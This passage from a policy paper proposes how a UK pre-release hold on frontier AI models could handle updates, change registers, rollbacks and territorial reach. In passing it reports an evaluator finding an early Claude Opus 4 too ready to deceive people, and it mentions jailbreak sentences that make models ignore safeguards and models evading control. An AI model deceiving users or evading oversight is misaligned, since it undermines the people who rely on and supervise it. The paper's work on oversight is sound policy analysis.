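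Illustrative wording might be: "A developer must not make a changed version of a reviewed model available without a fresh review if the change is material. A change is material if, compared with the last version reviewed, (a) it could reasonably be expected to make the model significantly more able or more inclined to cause a harm that the review considered, or to evade control; (b) it removes or weakens a safeguard that the review relied on; (c) the developer gives the model tools, autonomy or computing power beyond those tested, or offers it for a use that the review excluded; or (d) all training since that version has used more than one third of the computing used to train the original model. All changes since that version count together. A version that a customer makes on the developer's servers, or that a contractor makes for the developer, counts as the developer's own. A person who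 alters published weights is a developer under this Act only if their training exceeds the same one-third limit, or if the Secretary of State serves notice on them based on evidence from AISI that the altered version is significantly more dangerous."

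## Handling frequent updates without reviewing every one

Somebody has to apply that definition each time a developer changes a model. If officials fully reviewed every change themselves, they would soon have more reviews than they could staff. It would be more practical for developers to sort their own changes under rules that officials set, and for officials to check the sorting.

### The review load

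Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. If each review took 45 days, the waiting period in Senator Warner's second bill, the four models would need 180 days of review in 49 days, so Google alone would have three or four reviews open at any time. Five developers releasing at that pace would have about 18 open. If AISI's technical specialists did no other work, each review would get five or six of them.

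Those seven weeks may have been unusually busy. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) covers a slower period, which would have meant fewer than two reviews at a time. Exempting cheaper product lines would have exempted the best model Google had on sale in early September. Google designs its Flash models mainly for speed and low cost, but Gemini 3.8 Flash was then its highest-scoring model on Artificial Analysis's index, while the flagship Gemini 3.5 Pro was overdue.

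Reviewing updates between launches would add to the total review time. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, which at 45 days each would have needed another 225 days of review, not counting smaller changes. Google also updates models without giving them a new version number, as it did with the improved previews of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite that Willison (2025) describes.

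Faster reviews would help only a little. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* describes at least 20 business days, or four weeks, as appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks. At that rate, testing Google's four models would still have taken 112 days in sequence, or required more than two reviews at once, before anyone made a decision. Officials therefore have to do fewer full reviews.

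### Identifying the version and logging changes

Car regulators already deal with products that change after approval, since a car may download new software after an authority has approved its brakes and steering. Under UN Regulation 156 (2021), a manufacturer can give the software relevant to each approval an identification number, which must change if a modification leads to a new or extended approval. The manufacturer also keeps a register of the software versions covered by each number, before and after every update, with hashes or similar data to show whether anyone has altered the files.

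AI models need both a review number and hashes. Officials could issue a review number that covers the version they tested and any later versions that don't need a fresh review. The register would list a separate hash for each version. A law that relied on hashes alone would treat every small repair as a new model. A product name wouldn't distinguish between versions, since "GPT-4o" stayed the same through repeated updates.

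As well as describing the weights, the register should record the system prompt, the filters and their settings, the tools the model can use, and how long it may work on a task. Companies that have signed the Code of Practice already produce some of this information, because their reports to the EU's AI Office must include the system prompt and explain how the safeguards differ between versions.

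UN Regulation 156 also has a good list of what to record about each update. The manufacturer records the update's purpose, the systems it may affect, whether it affects anything an authority has approved, whether the manufacturer sought approval, and confirmation that the update passed its tests. An AI developer should add the hashes before and after the change, the total difference from the last reviewed version, and who classified the update. An entry for a corrected spelling mistake could be one line long.

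A car's software is divided by function, so an engineer can often show that a change to the radio does not affect the brakes. But training a model to write better French adjusts many of the same weights that it uses to answer questions about chemistry, so the developer cannot classify an update by its purpose. The Regulation's more useful test is whether the existing test results "no longer cover the vehicle after modification".

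For a model, the developer can answer that question by running a set of automated safety tests after every change to the weights. Similarly, under the Code of Practice, companies run lighter tests at "trigger points" they set in advance, such as a certain amount of extra training or a new group of users. If the results change, the company does a fuller assessment.

### Proceed, notify or wait

Once a change is in the log, the developer would put it into one of three categories:

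| Category | Which changes | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | Clearly not material, or within a plan AISI has approved | Runs the automated tests and releases the change |
| Notify | Possibly material | Sends AISI the log entry and test results five working days before release |
| Wait | Material | Holds the change back for a fresh review |

Most of the reduction in reviews comes from the middle category. Without it, developers would send anywhere from all to none of their doubtful changes for full review, depending on how cautious they were. AISI could let a notified change go ahead by doing nothing, or move it to "wait" if the test results looked worrying.

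Suppose a developer logs 100 changes in 90 days, of which 90 proceed, eight need notice and two must wait for a full review. If AISI spends two days on each notice and 45 on each full review, it would need 106 days of review time, or slightly more than one review at a time on average. Reviewing all 100 changes in full would take 4,500 days, or 50 reviews at a time.

The Online Safety Act already requires this kind of sorting, because providers must reassess risk before making a significant change. Under section 9, the new assessment need only cover the effects of the proposed change. That limit is worth copying, so that AISI does not have to repeat its biology tests when a developer changes only the tools a model uses for hacking.

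Ofcom's *Risk Assessment Guidance and Risk Profiles* (2026) says that a very minor or routine change should not require a new assessment. A change is likely to be significant if it alters the risk factors identified in the previous assessment or makes existing safety measures materially less effective. Even a fairly minor change can have a significant effect if the service is large. An AI developer with 500 million users should therefore send AISI more of the changes it is unsure about than a developer with 5,000.

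The Act sets no waiting period, which is reasonable for most online services because Ofcom can order improvements later. A standstill needs the "wait" category because some harms from a frontier model would be too serious to correct afterwards.

### Approving changes in advance

Developers can predict many of their changes. For example, they know they will replace a filter every few weeks as people find ways round it. Asking AISI about each replacement would waste time if AISI could agree once on what makes a replacement satisfactory.

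The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medical devices that use AI. Under its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop, test and introduce them, and what effects it expects (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). Companies can then avoid a new application for each change, even a significant one, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices*.

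A plan for a frontier model could state a limit and a pass mark for each type of change. The developer might promise that a new filter will let through no more of AISI's 1,000 test requests about weapons than the old one did. It might also plan to raise its agents' working limit from two hours to eight, a limit AISI had tested. A change that missed its pass mark would fall outside the plan, so the developer would have to notify AISI or wait.

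These plans suit medical devices better than general-purpose models. A device that looks for tumours on scans does one task, and doctors can check its answers against later diagnoses. But nobody can list everything a frontier model might learn from another month of reinforcement learning. AISI should therefore approve plans for filters, tools, working limits and narrow repairs, but refuse any plan that amounts to further training with no specified outcome.

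Plans should also expire, perhaps after six months. Signatories to the Code of Practice already have to describe how they intend to develop a model over the next six months and how future versions may differ, so they could reuse much of that material. If AISI learned that its tests missed a new kind of attack, it should be able to withdraw the plan early.

### Models similar to one already reviewed

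A developer may also launch a separate model that is no more dangerous than one officials have already tested, such as a smaller and cheaper version. The Code of Practice has a rule for these "similarly safe or safer" models. The developer compares the new model with a "safe reference model", one risk at a time, and has to show that:

- it does not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause that harm;
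- the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk;
- there is no known difference in design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could materially increase the risk.

The developer must also know enough about the reference model to make the comparison, and it usually knows that much only about its own models. If the new model qualifies, the developer does not have to arrange testing by independent evaluators or publish a summary of its report, but it must still do its own assessment of the model.

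If two of Google's four models had qualified under this rule, and AISI had spent a week checking each of those two, the total review time would have fallen from 180 days to 104, or about two reviews at a time.

A British version should be stricter in two ways. First, the reference model under a standstill should always be a version that AISI has tested. As a practical concession to models already in use, the Code lets a developer use a model that never went through the full assessment as a reference, if it was on the market before the Code was published and there is no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. Second, AISI should run a few tests of its own, because the developer gains weeks of sales if it decides that its new model is similar to the reference.

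The reference should also stay fixed, so that a series of slightly more capable models cannot each pass as similar to the one before.

Sometimes AISI will discover that a reference model is more dangerous than it thought. The Code gives the developer six months to find another reference or complete the assessment it skipped. Officials should not wait that long if the danger is serious. They could use the register to find the other models that relied on the same comparison, and order the developer to stop supplying those too.

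### When the released model differs from the tested one

Developers usually keep training a model while outsiders test it. The tested checkpoint may be weeks old by launch, and the released model may be more or less dangerous than the one tested. In May 2025 Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, advised Anthropic against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4 because it was too ready to deceive people. Anthropic attributed much of this behaviour to a fault that it corrected before launch, so the test probably overstated the danger of the released model.

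The newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview may be more dangerous than the earlier one, since it completed AISI's simulated network attack in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten. But if the two checkpoints were equally capable and completed nine of the 20 attempts between them, a gap at least that wide would occur by chance about 37% of the time. AISI would need roughly 40 attempts with each checkpoint to distinguish reliably between success rates of 30% and 60%. The newer checkpoint's success in a second simulation makes a real increase in capability more likely.

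Testing with few attempts also makes it easy for a developer to say that its final model is "not significantly different" from the tested one. The developer should have to show that the models are similar, using enough attempts to detect a difference that would matter. Finding no difference in ten attempts should not count as showing similarity.

Parliament could require developers to freeze a model at the start of a hold, so that AISI tests the exact version people will use. This could discourage developers from fixing faults found during the hold. If AISI found on day 20 that the model helped with nerve agents, the developer would have to restart the hold to train it to refuse, so it would have a reason to dispute the finding.

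It would be better to let training continue and check the final version. At least ten working days before the hold ends, the developer would file a hash of the model it intends to release and an account of all training since the tested checkpoint. AISI would repeat the tests whose results had worried it most. If the final model did about as well or worse on those, the hold would still end as scheduled. If it did much better, AISI could extend the hold long enough to test the new ability.

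On release day, the hash of the model on the developer's servers should match the hash the developer filed. If the developer found a last-minute bug, it would classify the fix under the same three categories as any other change.

### Security patches and rollbacks

Some changes cannot wait five days. If somebody publishes a sentence that makes a model ignore its safeguards, and thousands of people start using that sentence, the developer should block it within hours. The developer should then tell AISI within 24 hours and send test results within 72, the same intervals that the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill sets for reporting serious incidents.

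This exception needs a limit, because a developer could label almost any update a security patch. The patch should do only what is necessary to fix the fault. If the developer adds a new coding tool to the same update, the tool should go through the normal process. Retraining the model in a hurry is riskier than changing a filter, since it may alter behaviour unrelated to the fault. Where both would work, the developer should change the filter first and retrain later. A patch to ordinary server software can simply proceed, because it doesn't change the model's behaviour.

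Developers should normally be able to return to an older version without permission. A five-day notice period for doing so would have kept the flattering version of GPT-4o in use for most of another week. UN Regulation 156 requires vehicles to be able to restore the earlier software, or enter a safe state, after a failed update. AI developers should similarly keep their last reviewed version ready to run.

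When a developer restores older weights, it should keep any newer filter that fixes a weakness the older version may have. If the developer has added new tools since the review, running the old weights with those tools creates a combination that nobody has tested. That change would not be a true rollback, even though the hash of the weights would match the register. A developer also should not be able to go back to a version that officials have told it to withdraw.

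### System prompts and split changes

Developers edit system prompts too often for officials to read every draft. Editing them is also one of the quickest ways to correct a fault, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o. Most edits should proceed once the model has passed the automated tests.

A few words in a prompt can have a large effect. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages on X, and xAI blamed instructions that were separate from the underlying model and had been active for 16 hours. The developer should therefore keep the full text of each prompt and notify AISI before removing an instruction that the review relied on, such as one telling an agent to ask permission before it runs code. The developer's log should not include prompts that customers write for their own products, because those are not the developer's changes.

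A log makes it easier to enforce the rule that changes count together. If a developer lets its agents work for two hours at a time and adds an hour each month, no single entry looks important, but after six months the agents can work for eight hours. If every entry gives the total difference from the reviewed version, anyone reading the latest entry can see that the limit has quadrupled.

It is harder to spot different changes that are harmful only in combination, like those in the faulty GPT-4o update. A developer might give agents access to outside computers on Monday and loosen a filter on Wednesday. Developers should therefore test the complete version users will get, as well as each change separately.

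Developers also test updates on a small share of users before giving them to everyone. These trials belong in the log. One per cent of 500 million users is 5 million people, and a trial that large is a release by any ordinary standard.

### Who sorts the changes and who checks

The developer has to do the first sorting, because only its staff know what they have changed. It also has the strongest incentive to put changes in the "proceed" category. The Code of Practice suggests a partial remedy, which is to have a senior executive who supports and monitors risk management but is not responsible for research or products. That executive should sign the log. An engineer could classify routine changes, but the executive should personally approve putting any doubtful change in the "proceed" category.

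A legal requirement to name someone is better than a recommendation. According to the law firm Wiggin, 69 of the 104 risk assessment records that Ofcom reviewed under the Online Safety Act did not name the person responsible for online safety. The content of the records was better. Resolver's *What Ofcom's Year 1 Reviews Reveal About Year 2 OSA Risk Assessments* reports that Ofcom had substantive concerns about the approach of 11 providers and asked five to reconsider their conclusions about risk. All of them then sent revised versions or more information.

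Those figures suggest that most companies will make a reasonable attempt to assess themselves and that officials can catch some errors by reading the paperwork. But officials will not find a change in the paperwork if the developer left it out. Ofcom opened its investigation into X in January 2026, after the Grok images had already spread, and one of the questions was whether the company had updated its risk assessment before making significant changes.

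AISI should therefore check the live service as well. Ofcom researchers similarly examined X and Grok in February and March 2026, using accounts and devices under Ofcom's management, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*. Ofcom announced that audit in a public notice, but AISI should keep the dates of its checks secret so that a developer cannot tighten its filters for them.

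AISI cannot see a model's hash through an ordinary account, but it could ask the model the same few hundred questions each week and look for a sudden shift in the answers. Models' answers vary at random, so a shift would only be a reason to ask the developer for an explanation. If the explanation was poor, inspectors could compare the hash of the model on the servers with the one in the register.

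Officials should also check the classification of a random sample of the changes that went ahead without notice. Suppose a developer lists 300 such changes in a year and has misclassified 15 of them. If AISI checks 30 at random, it has about an 80% chance of finding at least one of the 15. If the developer has misclassified only one, the chance is just 10%. Because random checks can reveal frequent misclassification but will probably miss a single serious mistake, AISI should read every entry that involves new training or a weaker safeguard, and sample the rest.

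These checks require evidence that developers might otherwise delete. UN Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to keep documents available for at least ten years after they stop producing a type of vehicle. Ten years is reasonable for an AI developer's log and test results, which take up little space. The weights of every released version take up much more, but AISI needs them to retest a model because it cannot do so from a hash. Keeping the weights for two years would probably be enough.

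AISI should also examine how each developer makes these decisions. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* explains that approval under Regulation 156 is based on an audit of the manufacturer's management system, including interviews with those involved. The certificate lasts at most three years, and the authority can withdraw it. A similar sanction would suit AI developers. A developer that repeatedly misclassified changes could lose, for six months, the right to proceed without notice, which would hurt a fast-moving company more than a modest fine. An honest mistake that the developer reported itself should lead only to a review of that change.

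The rule might read as follows: "A developer must keep a register that identifies each reviewed version by a hash of its weights and records its system prompt, safeguards, tools and working limits. Before making a change available, the developer must record it and the combined effect of all changes since the last reviewed version. A named senior person who is not responsible for the launch must certify that the change is (a) not material, or within a plan that AISI has approved, in which case it may proceed; (b) possibly material, in which case the developer must give AISI five working days' notice; or (c) material, in which case it must await a fresh review. AISI may reclassify any change. The developer may make an urgent security fix immediately if the fix adds no new ability and the developer tells AISI within 24 hours. The developer may restore a reviewed version at any time if that version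 adds no untested tools, its safeguards are at least as strong as those in use, and officials have not ordered its withdrawal. If the version a developer intends to release differs from the one AISI tested, the developer must give AISI the final version at least ten working days before the hold ends."

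## What connects a release to the United Kingdom

None of the trial wording so far requires a release to happen in a particular place. Read literally, it would let a British minister forbid a Californian company to sell its model to a customer in Texas. British courts usually presume that Parliament legislates only for the UK, so they would narrow such an order, but nobody could be sure in advance by how much. The definition therefore needs a territorial link, meaning a fact about the release that brings it within UK law.

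Choosing what links a release to the UK is hard because most frontier developers are American or Chinese, their servers may be in several countries, and they usually release a model in much of the world at once. Smith points out that the UK has no general-purpose AI developer of its own. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. British organisations mostly get advanced AI through software subscriptions and cloud services, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).

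Parliament has to decide both which companies must obey an order and where the ban applies. For example, an order could bind a company because it has an office in Manchester, yet forbid only sales to people in the UK.

### Five possible links

Access by people in the UK is the link most closely tied to the danger, because it depends on whether they can use the model. It applies wherever the developer and its servers are. It is also very broad, since people in the UK can reach almost anything on the internet unless someone blocks it. For example, a two-person company in Peru could break UK law without having considered the UK. This breadth matters less for frontier models, which only a few large companies can build.

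A narrower link would cover only services aimed at the UK. Prices in pounds, British advertising or a UK sales team would be evidence of that aim. This test would be fairer to foreign companies because it would cover only those that chose to target the UK market. But a developer could sell to thousands of British customers in dollars through one global website and argue that it was not aiming at any particular country.

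If the developer has a UK establishment, such as a subsidiary or branch, officials can serve an order there and may find assets to pursue. But a UK office is weak evidence that a release reaches UK users. An American developer's London staff might work only on research, while a rival with no British office sells to many British banks. Developers could also escape the law by closing their UK offices, which would eliminate British jobs without protecting anyone.

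UK data centres are a worse link because a developer can send British customers' requests to Dublin instead of Slough, probably without the customers noticing. The link would also cover a server in Slough that answered only French customers.

A test based on development in the UK would miss nearly every frontier model, and development there is hard to prove. Getty Images sued Stability AI over the training of its image model, Stable Diffusion, but by the trial Getty accepted that there was no evidence the training had taken place in the UK and dropped that claim (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). Getty had a strong motive to find such evidence, and officials running a 90-day hold would have less time to look for it. Training can also take place on machines in one country under the direction of engineers in another.

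### The Online Safety Act's test

Section 4 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* offers a domestic model. A service "has links with the United Kingdom" if any one of these is true:

- it has a significant number of UK users;
- UK users are one of its target markets, or the only one;
- people can use it in the UK, and there are reasonable grounds to believe that content on it presents a material risk of significant harm to people there.

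The test does not depend on where the company's offices or servers are. The EU's AI Act likewise applies to developers outside the EU that place a model on the European market, as the Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) points out.

The test needs some changes for a standstill, because Parliament wrote it for services that are already running. Before launch, a model has no users to count. The third condition requires grounds to believe that there is a risk of harm, which officials may not have until the model has been tested. "Significant number" is also a poor measure of access for selected customers, because forty British companies with early access to a very capable model might not qualify.

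A standstill should keep the Act's focus on users in the UK, and a release should count as linked to the UK if it would enable anyone there to use the model. The Act needed a higher threshold to spare small foreign websites with few British visitors. A standstill doesn't need one, because frontier developers are few and have lawyers.

A release's link to the United Kingdom should depend on where its users are, not on their nationality. A developer can estimate a customer's location from their internet connection and billing address, but neither shows nationality. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality when the US order of June 2026 required it to.

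### Four releases

The table applies each link to four invented releases:

- An American company with no UK office opens an API to the world, charges in dollars and has many British customers.
- A Chinese company posts a model's weights on an American website.
- A laboratory develops a model with London staff and rented machines in Norway, and sells access only in the United States.
- A British bank's subsidiary in Singapore buys access to the American company's model while a UK hold is in force.

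"Doubt" again means that a competent lawyer could argue either side.

| Link | American API | Weights on a foreign site | London laboratory | Bank's subsidiary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access by people in the UK | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Covered if London staff use it |
| Service aimed at the UK | Doubt | Doubt | Not covered | Not covered |
| Developer's UK establishment | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
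| UK data centres | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Development in the UK | Not covered | Not covered | Doubt | Not covered |
| Online Safety Act test | Covered | Doubt | Not covered | Doubt |

An American developer can obey a hold by refusing British accounts while it sells to everyone else. Products that its customers build with the model are harder to control. If a firm in California builds the held model into an app that people use in Leeds, the developer is making the model available in the UK through that app. The developer would have to require the firm to block British users from the app or run an older model for them. Putting this condition into contracts before launch is much easier than changing thousands of contracts afterwards.

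The access link does not cover the London laboratory, and for an API that is probably right. A worldwide ban would stop the laboratory from selling to Americans while its rivals in San Francisco carried on, so it would have a good reason to move. If AISI found the model seriously dangerous, the government could consider export controls, which the US used in June.

People in the UK could download weights published abroad, and nobody could recall the copies. A developer that controls the weights from the UK should therefore not publish them anywhere during a hold. To decide where the weights are controlled from, officials should look at where the people with power over the files work. Otherwise a London developer could avoid the restriction by having its parent company in California publish the weights.

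The bank's case depends on who uses the model. If staff in London log in through the Singapore account, people in the UK have access and the hold should apply. The developer may be unable to tell that this is happening, so the bank should be liable if it knew about the hold and arranged the access. If staff in Singapore use the model for clients in Singapore, the hold should not apply, even though the group's profits go to London.

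It is less clear what should happen if a bank's London staff email questions to colleagues in Singapore, who put them to the model and send back the answers. The London staff plainly have access if the relay is automatic, but not if they only receive an occasional report written in Singapore. Investigating such reports would also be a poor use of officials' time. International banks would have an advantage over a building society with no branch abroad, but only while the hold lasted.

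The duties on internal use need their own link to the UK, because nobody outside the company has access to the model. They should apply if staff or machines in the UK use the model, or if the developer intends to supply it in the UK later. A company in California might ignore a British demand for information about its internal research, but it is more likely to answer if it wants to sell the finished model in the UK.

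### Blocking users in the UK

Developers would usually comply by geoblocking, which means refusing connections from UK internet addresses. Ofcom accepts this under the Online Safety Act, and says that if services would rather shut out British users than protect them, that "is their choice". Four file-sharing services blocked UK users and Ofcom closed its investigations into them, according to the law firm Bristows.

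A block has to work, though. An online suicide forum, the subject of Ofcom's first investigation under the Act, blocked UK IP addresses in July 2025. Its landing page at first promoted ways round the block, but the forum removed these after Ofcom intervened. MLex's *Platforms must actively maintain geoblocks to comply with law, UK regulator says* (2025) reports that in November 2025 Ofcom had evidence that British users could still reach the forum through a mirror site, a copy at another web address. In May 2026 Ofcom found the forum's provider in breach of its duties and fined it about £950,000, saying that it had not applied its restrictions effectively or consistently.

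A virtual private network (VPN) gets around even a well-maintained block by making a user in Leeds appear to be in Amsterdam. A forum has little other information about its visitors, but an AI company often has a billing address, a telephone number and the name of an employer, so officials can expect more of it. The law should require the developer to take reasonable steps to keep out UK users, using the information it already holds. The developer should be in breach if ten thousand accounts pay with British bank cards, but not if one student gets through with a VPN.

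Geoblocking is much weaker for weights than for API access. An API user has to get past the block each time they use the model, while someone downloading weights only has to do it once. Anyone in another country can also download the weights lawfully and post them on a site with no block.

Some foreign hosts would still obey. Civitai, a site that hosts image models, blocked UK visitors on 24 July 2025 because of the Online Safety Act. In its notice, the site complained of biometric age checks, complex risk assessments and personal liability for staff, according to the forum thread *Civitai, a popular platform for hosting AI-generated images and a model repository*. The block also cut British users off from the site's harmless content. An order to a hosting site should therefore name the files it covers, so that the site can comply without blocking UK users altogether.

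A developer with no British assets might ignore both the hold and the fine. A court-ordered block, like those Ofcom can seek under the Online Safety Act, would be too broad. Developers commonly serve several models from one internet address, so blocking that address would also cut off older models that hospitals and businesses were using lawfully.

### What a hold can prevent

A UK hold can prevent lawful supply to people in the UK. Until AISI had finished its work, reputable developers would keep the model out of their UK apps, cloud companies would not offer it in the UK, and British businesses would not build on it. People in the UK with a casual interest in nerve agents would therefore not have easy access to the model through a phone app.

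A British hold cannot stop people from copying weights, using the model abroad or attacking Britain from another country. The UK has less than 1% of the world's population, so nearly everyone who might attack a British hospital's computers lives somewhere else. If the model is on sale there, the hold does not affect them. A hold does more against dangers that require someone to be in the UK, such as a poisoning, though a determined poisoner could use a VPN to reach the model.

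For a model whose main danger is hacking, a hold that applied only in Britain could even do harm, because foreign attackers would have the model while British security teams waited. Smith gives the example of a flaw in PHP, a programming language that experts estimate 70% of websites use. Somebody found the flaw in October 2026 with OpenAI's tools. British defenders need tools like these as soon as attackers elsewhere have them, so officials should give defenders consent to use the model by the day it launches abroad. If a developer publishes the weights abroad, officials should reconsider the whole hold, as they would after a leak.

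These limits make early testing more valuable. If AISI finds a fault before the worldwide launch and the developer fixes it, everyone gets the safer version, including people whom British law cannot protect or restrain.

### The study of delayed releases

Companies already delay some models in the UK or withhold them. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), covers 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It found that 7% of releases came to the UK later than to the US or not at all, compared with 11% for the EU.

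These percentages do not give the length of a typical wait. A model's web app and API can also launch on different dates. Anthropic's web app for Claude 3 Opus reached the EU 71 days late, but the API opened there at the same time as in the US. A British drafter would have to count the API launch as the release, because the model was available from then on.

The researchers found 68 cases of delay or non-release, and tentatively attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation. The 68 cases probably count a model twice if a company held it back from both markets, because 7% and 11% of 375 add up to about 68. Data protection law was the main regulatory cause, especially its rules on training with personal data. Nine cases had other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or poor language support. Meta had the highest rates of delay or non-release, at about 15% in the UK and 26% in the EU.

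The UK never had to wait for the model that ranked highest at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of overall ability. In the first five months of 2026, no publicly released model was late or missing in either market. Some models, including Claude Mythos, went only to selected organisations.

The study shows that companies can launch a model in one country and hold it back in another, so a hold limited to the UK is practicable. It does not directly measure what a standstill would do, because data protection law delays models as a side effect, while a standstill would delay them on purpose and would apply to the leading models, for which Britain has not had to wait. John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study, does not argue against regulation, but told Markeviciute (2026), in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, that policymakers should treat delays as one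 factor when they design rules for AI.

### Reynolds's objection

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, thinks the risk of losing access to frontier models outweighs the benefits of a law. On 6 December 2026 he told the BBC that the difficulty would come if Britain took a legal step and "lost access to the frontier models" as a result. *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he opposed a legal duty to have models independently tested before release. He said that no country could pass such a law on its own, and that rules with no companies to apply them to are no better than companies with no rules. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes him as saying that it is "not as easy" as passing a law.

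The day before, Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, had called for developers to give independent researchers access to advanced models, including open-weight ones, before commercial release. She compared this with safety assessment in aviation and pharmaceuticals. She wants testing to become an established requirement, which does not have to mean a British statute. The government hopes to agree common safeguards through its presidency of the G20 in 2027. According to Business Quarter, Andy Burnham has not ruled out introducing protections before those talks conclude.

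Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. He is right about the law, since Britain already applies its product safety rules to foreign-made goods and can also regulate a company that sells a model to British customers. But Parliament cannot make a company sell in Britain. A developer might accept a delay to keep its EU customers but decide that the smaller British market does not justify one.

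GovAI's findings support a moderate version of Reynolds's worry, since regulation apparently caused most of the delays. They do not suggest that companies abandon the UK whenever it regulates them. GovAI also found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had caused delays, although the data end before the EU could enforce its rules on general-purpose models.

Britain can also lose access without passing any law. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the June order cut off British customers along with everyone else, and that Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, named Britain among those shut out. The US lifted the controls on 30 June and Anthropic planned to start restoring access the next day, according to a notice that Willison (2026) reproduces. GovAI suggests that American security concerns may now be a greater barrier than European regulation.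 Britain therefore has reason to prepare for interruptions, but little reason to add a second cause of its own.

Citing reporting by *The Guardian*, Constantin says officials specifically fear that AISI might lose its early access to American models if a new regulator is created. This is the most serious drawback, because AISI's testing before launch can protect Britain from users abroad, which a hold cannot do. If developers stopped cooperating, the UK might have the power to delay models but much less ability to tell which ones to delay.

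Parliament can reduce that risk by counting voluntary testing towards a hold, as it could also count early notice of internal use. A developer that gave AISI a near-final model 90 days before its American launch could then release the model in Britain on the same day. Reynolds's objection is stronger against a law meant to slow AI development than against a hold on these terms, but nobody will know how American developers would respond until a government tries it.

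The territorial wording might read: "This order applies if the developer makes the model available to a person in the United Kingdom, wherever the developer and its servers are. It does not prevent supply to people elsewhere. A developer does not breach it if a person in the United Kingdom gains access despite reasonable steps to prevent it, provided the developer maintains those steps and does not help anyone avoid them. Those steps include using what the developer knows about its customers' locations, and requiring companies that build on the model to keep it from users in the United Kingdom. A developer that controls a model's weights from the United Kingdom must not publish them anywhere while the order is in force. A person who knows of the order must not arrange access for people in the United Kingdom through a company or account abroad. The duties on internal use apply if staff or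 machines in the United Kingdom use the model, or if the developer intends to make it available here."
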